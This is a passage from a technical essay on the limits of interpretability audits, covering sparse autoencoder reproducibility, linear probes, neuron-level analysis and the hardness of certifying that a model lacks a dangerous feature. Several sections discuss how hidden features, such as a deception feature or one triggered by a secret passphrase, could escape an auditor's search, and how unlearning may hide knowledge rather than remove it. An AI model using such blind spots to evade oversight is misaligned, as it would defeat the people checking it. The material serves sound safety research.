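Some training methods come with proofs of recovery. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that activations are sparse combinations of features with non-negative strengths, and allow more features than dimensions. During training, their algorithm adjusts each SAE unit's bias, a number added to its input before the nonlinear step, so that the unit is active neither too often nor too rarely. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model. The proof uses a wide SAE, so that some units have good starting points by chance. This result is an SAE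 counterpart to the guarantees for classical dictionary learning, but it is unknown whether a language model's activations meet its conditions. Chen and colleagues also tested a more elaborate version of the algorithm on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than TopK SAEs did.

Nelson and colleagues improved recovery by changing the SAE's design. Their synthetic data had 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, with 40 present at a time, each with a positive or negative strength. An ordinary TopK SAE effectively allows only positive strengths, so it needs two opposite columns for each feature. They first allowed negative strengths, then replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times and added a penalty that keeps features used together close to perpendicular. The penalty made little difference on its own. The table gives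 the reconstruction error and the average cosine similarity between the matched columns of two training runs.

| SAE design | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| Five-step encoder and penalty added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

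The two runs of the final design had so little error on the synthetic data that both probably found the true dictionary. The number of features present, 40, exceeds √768 (about 28), so the ordinary SAE's failure is again due to its design and not a computational barrier.

The middle row also shows that the encoder and the dictionary can fail separately. The two dictionaries matched closely, but the features the SAEs marked as present overlapped by only 49%. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search on the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the same replacement barely helped because the dictionaries were wrong.

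The improvements did not carry over to Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the final design had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't determine a single dictionary. One of their theorems guarantees that two SAEs will nearly agree if both have low error, features used together are nearly perpendicular, and the combinations of features are varied enough. Real activations may not meet those conditions. Another theorem shows that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate and still mark different features as present.

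### Different features from different random seeds

Researchers can't settle this by comparing losses, because that requires the true dictionary, which nobody has for a language model. They can instead train several SAEs on the same data and compare them with one another.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the units of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A unit counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of such units was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 units trained on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 units trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

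Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these units still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. An auditor who trains only one SAE would therefore miss many interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would have learned.

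If the objective had a single best dictionary and training always found it, the runs would agree. Because they disagree, at least one of those conditions must fail, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima. In their experiments, longer training increased the overlap between runs, while wider SAEs and more active units reduced it. An older design that penalises the sum of the feature activations was more consistent than TopK.

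If one run had a clearly lower loss than the rest, optimisation must have failed in the others. If all the losses were nearly equal, the objective might have several equally good solutions. But even the run with the lowest loss could have learned the wrong features, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment.

Some of the disagreement may come from the data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones were rare and responded to surface details of the text. Different runs still found the same low-dimensional subspaces for the unstable features, but divided them into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced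 this pattern in synthetic data whose true features each occupied several dimensions.

If activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane, two SAEs can both find the plane and still share no features. No algorithm could do better, because nothing in the data distinguishes one pair of directions from another. This is less serious for an auditor than a hidden feature, because the auditor's list still includes the subspace.

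### More data makes features more reproducible

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a shortage of data explains the disagreement. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction improved little after the smallest budgets, but features became steadily more reproducible. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

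| Training activations | BatchTopK SAE | SAE with a penalty on strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference but shared only about one feature in fifty with it. Researchers who stop adding data when reconstruction levels off will therefore stop too early if they care about individual features.

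The figures may overstate how reproducible the features are. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs in detail, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of units, that would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same initial weights. If they did, SAEs trained from different seeds could agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features under four conditions. Both must have the same objective, the sample must be large enough to represent that objective accurately, training must approach the best solution for that sample, and that solution must be unique up to reordering. The rise in matches suggests that limited data is part of the problem, but the experiment can't separate the other causes. The theorem also doesn't show that the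 shared features are the ones the network uses, because two SAEs can converge to the same wrong dictionary if their objective is wrong.

### Knockoff tests for spurious features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical test to individual features, whereas the studies of seeds and data check whether a feature appears again. The test uses knockoffs, which are artificial variables with the same correlations as the real ones but no additional information about the outcome. If a real feature predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, its apparent usefulness may be due to chance or to other features.

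Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units of an SAE with 32,768, trained on Pythia-70M, and recorded their strengths on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then predicted whether each review was positive or negative from all 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. A feature's score W was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. Useless features should have positive and negative scores equally often, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The test picks the lowest threshold t that satisfies

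(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula holds only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. On average, no more than about 10% of the features such a test selects should be false discoveries.

The test measures only whether a feature helps predict the sentiment of film reviews, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A genuine feature for French text would probably fail, as would one that duplicates another feature. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that accurately imitate the real features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, even though SAE feature strengths are often exactly zero.

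An auditor could use a similar test to avoid false alarms, for example by checking which features predict deceptive answers in a labelled set. The test would not help find missing features, because it examines only units that the SAE already has, and it excludes most of the rare ones by starting with the 512 most active.

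## Whether labels, weights and the training process close the gap

An auditor usually has more information than the searcher in a planted problem, who receives only samples. People can supply labels by writing texts that do or don't express a concept, and anyone who holds a network's weights can read them, run the network and alter its activations. Labels make a named concept easy to find even where unlabelled activations leave a wide gap. Weights and experiments can also reveal unnamed concepts if the network uses them, though reading the weights raises its own difficulties.

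### Linear probes need about d labelled examples

A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled activations to detect one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the simplest method, which is to run the network on many inputs about cats, average the activations, and treat the result as the cat direction. Subtracting the average over inputs without cats removes whatever all activations have in common.

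To see how many examples this takes, suppose a feature is present on half of all inputs and accounts for a share f of the variance along its own direction in a whitened layer of d dimensions. The difference between the average activations with and without the feature is the feature's direction multiplied by 2√f, plus random error. With n labelled activations, the squared length of the signal is 4f and that of the error is about 4d/n, so they are equal at n = d/f. For d = 4,096 and f = 10%, that is about 41,000 activations. Ten times as many bring the estimate to within about 18 degrees of the true direction.

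The formula d/f also holds for rarer features. The table shows d/f for four of the invented features from the earlier discussion of hidden directions, again without constant factors.

| Present on | Share of variance (f) | Efficient methods, no labels | With labels | Labelled examples that contain the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of inputs | 10% | 1.6 million | 41,000 | 41 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 1% | 1.6 billion | 410,000 | 410 |
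| 0.1% of inputs | 0.1% | 1.6 trillion | 4.1 million | 4,100 |
| 50% of inputs | 10% | 1 trillion | 41,000 | 20,500 |

Labels help so much because they let us estimate a direction by averaging labeled examples, instead of guessing directions and testing them. Averaging shrinks the error in all 4,096 dimensions at once.

In the single-index model, a similar task, the data are Gaussian in every direction, and each data point has a label that depends only on its projection onto a hidden direction θ. Without the labels, nothing would distinguish θ from any other direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that about d labelled examples are enough in principle, but that statistical query algorithms need about d^(s/2), or d if that is larger. The generative exponent s plays the same role as the moment order in non-Gaussian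 component analysis. Among data points with a given label, the projections onto θ may not be Gaussian, and s is the lowest order at which a moment differs from its Gaussian value for some label.

A label for whether a concept is present normally shifts the average projection, so s = 1 and there is no gap. A label for extreme values in either direction leaves the average at zero but changes the variance, so s = 2 and about d examples are still enough. Chen, Wu and colleagues give an example with a gap, in which the label is x² exp(−x²). Nearly every value of this label corresponds to projections of two sizes, one below 1 and one above, in proportions that keep their mean square at exactly 1. The fourth moment is the first to change, so efficient algorithms need about d² examples, or 17 million for d = 4,096. An auditor's yes-or-no label is unlikely to have such a precise balance by accident.

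All of this requires someone to have thought of the concept already. An auditor can't write examples of a concept nobody has thought of, and guessing the labels is hopeless because 41,000 activations have 2⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes-or-no labellings. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features partly to catch dangers nobody had thought to look for, and probes can't provide such a list.

### Labels that also track something else

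A probe may find the wrong direction even for a named concept. If most of the false statements in an auditor's examples are about geography, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements will point partly towards geography. One remedy is to collect examples from several sources, which researchers call environments, and look for a direction whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

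Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct a case where this remedy is possible in principle but apparently infeasible. Each data point has a block of coordinates Z and one extra coordinate W. The label depends on Z only through its projection onto a hidden sparse direction v. W also correlates with the label, but more strongly in one environment than in the other. Given two environments and a polynomial number of examples, an exhaustive search finds v. It scores every direction on a fine grid, favouring directions that predict the label and penalising those whose covariance with it changes between environments. An efficient algorithm that found v from the same data would contradict an assumption that Zhou and colleagues state at the outset.

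The hardness result rests mostly on that assumption, which is that a sampler exists whose labelled data determine v and that no efficient algorithm can recover v from them. The theorem adds the spurious coordinate and shows that recovering v remains hard. Zhou and colleagues say planted clique motivates the assumption, but they don't claim that the assumption follows from the known reductions.

They also note that the assumption does not describe the simple model in which the covariance between Z and the label points along v, because averaging can sometimes solve that model. Ordinary probes rely on this kind of covariance. The result shows that labels need not always close the gap, but it gives little reason to doubt probes for concepts that shift the average activation.

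For those concepts, a poor choice of environments is a more likely problem. In a Gaussian version of the task, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to (d − 1)/(Eγ²) for a single direction, where E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious correlations differ between them. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 4,096 and two environments, this gives about 2,000 examples at γ = 1 and 200,000 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0, the data may not determine the direction. An auditor would gain more from a second set of false statements on quite different subjects than from ten more sets about geography.

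### The argument that training already found the feature

Unnamed concepts still need another approach. One tempting argument is that they can't be too hard to find, because gradient descent, an efficient algorithm, learned every feature in the trained network in limited time and from limited data. By this reasoning, an auditor with similar time and data should be able to find them too.

This is partly right, because training also has computational limits. The standard example is learning sparse parities, where each input is a list of D random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. Any smaller group of coordinates is uncorrelated with the target, so a learner that has found k − 1 of the right coordinates has no sign that it is close.

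Suppose D = 1,000 and k = 10. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten coordinates. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 90 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. A small network can also represent the answer. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) note in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that the number of neurons needed for a known parity grows with k but not with D.

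Discovering the parity by gradient descent takes far more neurons or examples. Singh and colleagues study an idealised learner that receives each entry of the gradient with a small error. If the true entries are smaller than the error, the learner can receive a gradient of zero for many different targets, so its weights never change. More varied neurons make the signal easier to detect, and more fresh examples reduce the error. For the kind of network they analyse, the number of effectively different neurons multiplied by the number of examples must reach about D^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, this product is a million for k = 3, which is easy to reach, but 10²⁷ for k = 10, so a network with a million different neurons would need 10²¹ examples.

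These bounds don't cover every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves noiseless parities quickly. But networks learn by gradient descent, so they are unlikely to learn a parity of ten inputs from random examples. Auditors therefore don't need to worry much about such features unless someone builds them in deliberately.

Single-index models also show that ordinary training can be worse at finding the direction θ than the best known efficient algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent starts from a random direction, whose overlap with θ is about 1/√d. For s = 4 and d = 4,096, the useful part of each gradient shrinks with the cube of that overlap, or 1/262,144, while the random part has a length of about 64. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues, standard stochastic gradient descent therefore needs about d^(s−1) examples, which is about 69 billion in this example.

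Their modified training method needs only about d^(s/2) examples, or 17 million, and in their experiments with the label x² exp(−x²) the number needed grew at roughly this rate. If θ has k nonzero entries, with k well below √d, about k^s examples are enough, which is 10,000 for k = 10. An auditor who had the same labelled examples as ordinary training could therefore search at least as well as training did.

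### Training had targets, and never had to name what it found

The argument fails for an auditor who doesn't have those labels. In the parity problem, someone who sees only the inputs can learn nothing about which coordinates matter, because they are all independent coin tosses. In the single-index model, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in every direction. Training succeeds in both cases because the labels depend on the relevant coordinates or direction.

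For a language model, the targets include the next word at every position in the training text and, later in training, the rewards given to its answers. Developers often release a model's weights without the text or the rewards. An auditor who works for the developer may have all of these, but rerunning the training would only produce another network whose features nobody has named.

Training is also a different problem from auditing. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to make predictions accurate, and no step of it produced a list of directions. Making something that contains a structure can be much easier than recovering the structure afterwards. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers could recover them from the product in any reasonable time. Planting a clique in a graph is also quick, even when no fast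 way to find it is known. Zhou and colleagues' assumed sampler is a closer parallel to training, because it generates data with a hidden direction v without using v at any step. So efficient training does not imply that the features it produced can be extracted efficiently.

The comparison with factoring doesn't show that extraction is hard either. Multiplying two primes leaves only their product, but training leaves the weights, which the network needs in order to use its features on the next input.

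### Weights, gradients and experiments

Any feature that affects the output must affect some later computation, and an auditor can examine that computation. Suppose someone has built a network that computes the parity of 10 inputs out of 1,000. An auditor can find those 10 inputs in 1,001 runs by running the network once, then flipping each input in turn and checking whether the answer changes. Learning the same thing by gradient descent would have taken something like 10²¹ examples, because the inputs would have been random instead of chosen.

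Gradients can also reveal directions inside a network. If some later quantity depends on the activation h only through its inner product with a direction w, then the gradient of that quantity with respect to h is a multiple of w. A single backward pass therefore gives the direction, as long as the gradient is nonzero at the chosen input. This holds for any distribution of activations along w, so an auditor who could find such a quantity could recover w even if the activations followed the Gaussian pancake distribution from continuous learning with errors.

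Isolating a single direction is difficult because a real network's output depends on many directions at once, and the gradient is a weighted sum of them. If only a few have large weights on each input, separating them is again a dictionary learning problem, with gradients in place of activations. A researcher who had tried to optimise a related measure for sparsity called it "very brittle" in the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

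The directions that later layers read also differ from the columns of the dictionary D, which describe what earlier layers write. For example, if two features are written along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a later unit that measures the first without interference from the second must read along a direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (1, −0.75). This is 37 degrees from the direction in which the first feature was written. An auditor who compares an SAE's columns directly with a later layer's weights could therefore miss that the layer reads the feature.

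Researchers can use information about later layers to settle questions that they cannot settle from activations alone. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical pattern, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Methods that study each layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, are likely to find features of the activations.

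In one example, the inputs are coloured shapes, with ten colours and ten shapes. An SAE can describe each activation with two features out of 20, one for the colour and one for the shape, or with one feature out of 100, such as "red square". The second description has fewer active features, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The network may use either, and the activations alone do not determine which. If the next layer responds to red regardless of shape, the separate colour and shape features are the better account.

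Of the four reasons for missing a feature, the one that applies here is that the data don't determine the answer. No amount of computation on the same activations would help, but looking at the next layer might.

One objection from readers of the post was that "red square" and "red circle" together contain the same information as "red", so the choice matters less than whether people can understand the features. Another was that researchers can already test a feature by changing it and watching the output. The authors agreed that their argument was not conclusive, but replied that if finding the model's features requires information about its later computations, studying activations in isolation has failed to find them. Studying activations from more layers may not be enough either. If the data lie on a curve and a layer merely rotates it, a method that looks at activations before and after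 the layer may still divide the curve into features that the network never uses.

Weights can also be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features would not make a network's connections easy to read, because the features pass through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. The apparent connection between a feature that one layer writes and a direction that another reads is their inner product, which is rarely exactly zero even when the two are unrelated. A million such features and a million such directions form a trillion pairs. If they were all random and unrelated in 4,096 dimensions, the largest inner product would be about 0.12.

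Turner and colleagues call connections between features interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some join features that never occur together. Earlier work had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps, a method they tested in a one-layer transformer. An auditor therefore needs data as well as weights to tell real connections from accidental ones.

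Experiments have a related weakness, because a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations doesn't necessarily stand for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. These results also cast doubt on the assumption behind dictionary learning that a concept has one direction and a strength. More encouragingly, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

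### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Little search would be needed if the features were already separate in the weights. The obvious candidates are the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinear function to many weighted sums. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and write to. The neurons' contribution to the residual stream is therefore h = Dx, where D contains their output vectors, x contains their activations, and both are known.

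The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and prompted the model with "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 described the model as someone or something other than an AI. One prompt can't establish what a neuron does, but the project shows that testing every neuron is feasible, unlike testing 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ directions.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.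 In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

According to Cammarata, neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and Cammarata advises against treating it as too precise.

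A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised MLP blocks.

- *Sparsity.* Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- *Prediction.* Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
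- *Simulation.* Removing a neuron's strong activations damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though Tigges and colleagues say that some really do combine unrelated roles.

In Anthropic's study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, not only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two inputs that have little in common, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most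 layers.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs, which were designed to replace neurons as the unit of analysis. Neurons are also part of the network, so unlike many SAE features, they don't depend on the random seed used to train an SAE.

### Objections to the neuron findings

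The sparsity figure is less reassuring in absolute terms. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete explanation of how the largest model processes one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one had a clear meaning.

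Goodfire's figure also came from one model and left out a block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, inneratom-ai calculate that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. They had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire tested.

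The blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking whether the results extend to nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn within a single prompt. An auditor would care more about these inputs than about ordinary text. If a neuron usually responds to cookery but also responds to a secret passphrase, a description based on ordinary text will mention only cookery, so the auditor will have the neuron on their list without knowing what makes it dangerous.

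The Anthropic result depends on the J-lens, the instrument used to read neurons' outputs. The J-lens averages, over many positions in text, a table of how later values respond to small changes in earlier ones, and very noisy positions can corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). It also detects only some of what a model represents. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as sitting on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing (2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A neuron could add one concept that the lens detects and another that it doesn't.

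### What share of features the neurons cover

Nobody knows what share of a model's features lie along single neurons. Cammarata's 90% is instead the share of neuron poles that have one main function. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, 900 of which represent one feature each. Those 900 neurons cover 47% of the layer's features if combinations of neurons represent another 1,000, but less than 1% if combinations represent another 100,000. In both cases, a study of individual neurons would find that 90% of them represent one feature each.

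There are reasons to expect high coverage within the MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and points out that one method for breaking MLP weights into parts found fewer active parts than neurons. But Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. SAE researchers often study residual-stream activations, and the theorems about features outnumbering dimensions apply there.

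Features in the residual stream need not match single neurons. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, also writes to the stream. Facts seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An auditor could recognise the topic such a group represents without having a single direction for the fact.

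Neurons are useful for finding things without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that neurons capture many concepts approximately, and that labels still add information when someone knows what to look for.

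The features least likely to have a neuron of their own are also among the hardest to recover from activations. A weak feature could slightly influence hundreds of neurons that each mainly serve another function. Its effects would then be among the weak activations that Goodfire's sparsity test removes. Removing them raises average loss by only 2.9%, but an average over ordinary text reveals little about a feature that matters on one input in a million. The weights would still contain the connections that read the feature, but an auditor would have to find a faint pattern spread across many neurons and distinguish it from interference. No theorem or experiment yet shows how hard that search is.

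## What an interpretability audit can and cannot guarantee

An auditor who searches a network for a dangerous feature and finds nothing can easily claim too much. The auditor might make any of three similar-sounding claims, but they correspond to tasks that theorists treat separately.

| Claim | Task | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We found this feature" | Recovery | A direction, and experiments showing that the model uses it |
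| "We would probably have found a feature of this kind" | Detection power | The share of known features of this kind that the same search finds |
| "The model has no feature of this kind" | Certification | A proof, or an algorithm that never gives a false all-clear |

Detection power is the probability that a search finds a feature of a given kind if the network has one.

Failing to find something in a model doesn't prove that it is absent, though people often treat it as proof. For example, developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, then test whether it can still answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget material on cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low test score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

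Certifying that something is absent also requires an exact definition of it. For example, an algorithm can certify that no direction has a variance above 2 because variance is precisely defined. Nobody has defined a deception feature that precisely, so no algorithm could currently certify that a model lacks one, even with unlimited computation.

### Certifying absence can be harder than finding

Defining a property precisely doesn't always make it feasible to certify. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) studies a problem where an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal solution, but apparently no efficient algorithm can prove that nothing much better exists.

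The problem starts with a symmetric n × n matrix W of random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is about 2. The searcher chooses a vector x whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n, and its score is xᵀWx. By analogy, x could combine all the neurons in a layer using weights of equal size, and the score could measure how suspicious the combination looks.

The largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound of about 2 on the score of any x. Taking the signs of the matching eigenvector gives an x that scores about 1.27. The highest possible score is about 1.526. Montanari's algorithm finds an x that scores arbitrarily close to this maximum in polynomial time, assuming a widely believed conjecture from statistical physics.

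Suppose an auditor would be alarmed by any score above 1.7. No x scores that high, and a good search finds nothing above 1.526, but the eigenvalue rules out only scores above 2. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a bound that is lower than 2 by any fixed amount. If they are right, the auditor has no efficient way to prove that no x scores above 1.7. If the alarm level were 2.5, the eigenvalue would be enough to prove that no x exceeds it.

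Certification is harder because the algorithm must never give a false bound, even for a table that would almost never arise by chance. Bandeira and colleagues construct such tables by drawing a random W, keeping its eigenvalues, and rotating the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to line up with a hidden vector of the allowed kind, which then scores nearly 2. An algorithm that certified a bound of 1.7 for most random tables could never certify it for these altered ones, so its answers would distinguish the two kinds of table.

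Distinguishing them is essentially a PCA problem in which the data vary less along the hidden direction than along any other. Bandeira and colleagues show that low-degree polynomials fail at this with the amount of data available. The general low-degree conjecture has proved false, so this result is weaker evidence of hardness than it was in 2019.

Random 3-SAT has a similar gap. If a random formula has many more conditions than variables, a random assignment satisfies about seven-eighths of the conditions, and no assignment does much better. But sum-of-squares bounds suggest that even the weaker claim that no assignment satisfies every condition is hard to prove, unless there are far more than n^1.5 conditions for n variables. For 10,000 variables, n^1.5 is a million. A random formula with 10,000 variables and 100,000 conditions almost certainly has no solution, but these bounds suggest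 no efficient algorithm could prove it.

The best search method may be the wrong one for certifying an upper bound on what any search could find. Every convex relaxation produces such a bound along with its answer, which is harder than searching alone. Bandeira and colleagues therefore expect relaxations to find worse vectors than Montanari's algorithm, which does not certify a bound.

### Short explanations that may be hard to find

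A certificate can exist even if no efficient algorithm can produce it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural network behaviour, conjectured in 2023 that a weaker kind of certificate exists for some very surprising properties. Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) sets out the conjecture, which builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

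The conjecture concerns circuits of reversible logic gates, which turn each string of 3n bits into another. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has some special structure. An auditor might want to establish a similar absence, for example that no prompt of a certain type leads to a certain type of answer.

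According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking algorithm that takes the circuit and a short hint about its structure. Every circuit with the property has a hint that the checker accepts, but 99% of random circuits have no such hint. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

The checker may accept some circuits that lack the property, so its approval does not prove that a circuit has it. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the rest. The relevant inputs take only 2ⁿ distinct values on the remaining bits, and on average about one of these values gives an output ending in n zeros. By chance, about 37% of such circuits have no such value. The checker must accept those circuits, and it may be unable to distinguish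 them from the other 63%.

No proof of the conjecture appears to be known. Nobody has publicly refuted it either, because a refutation would prove that P ≠ NP, which is still open. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

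The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such explanations for neural networks so that computers can use them to detect unusual behaviour and estimate the risk of rare failures, without people needing to understand them. But in a forum version of the post, Neyman noted that ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a newer agenda built around the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, the principle is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm could give an auditor a better estimate of how often a model fails, but an estimate can't guarantee that the model never fails.

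Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the hints. As with planted clique, a hint can be easy to check but hard to find. An auditor could quickly check an explanation supplied by a developer but be unable to find it from the model alone.

### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Audits often try to identify a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many natural versions of this task are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. These include some versions that require only an approximate answer.

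A network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so an auditor can't test them all to find the smallest one that reproduces a behaviour. Even checking a single candidate on every input can be hard. For example, a network can encode a logical formula by outputting 1 for inputs that satisfy it and 0 for all others. A candidate circuit that always outputs 0 matches this network on every input only if the formula has no solution, so verifying the circuit requires proving that no solution exists.

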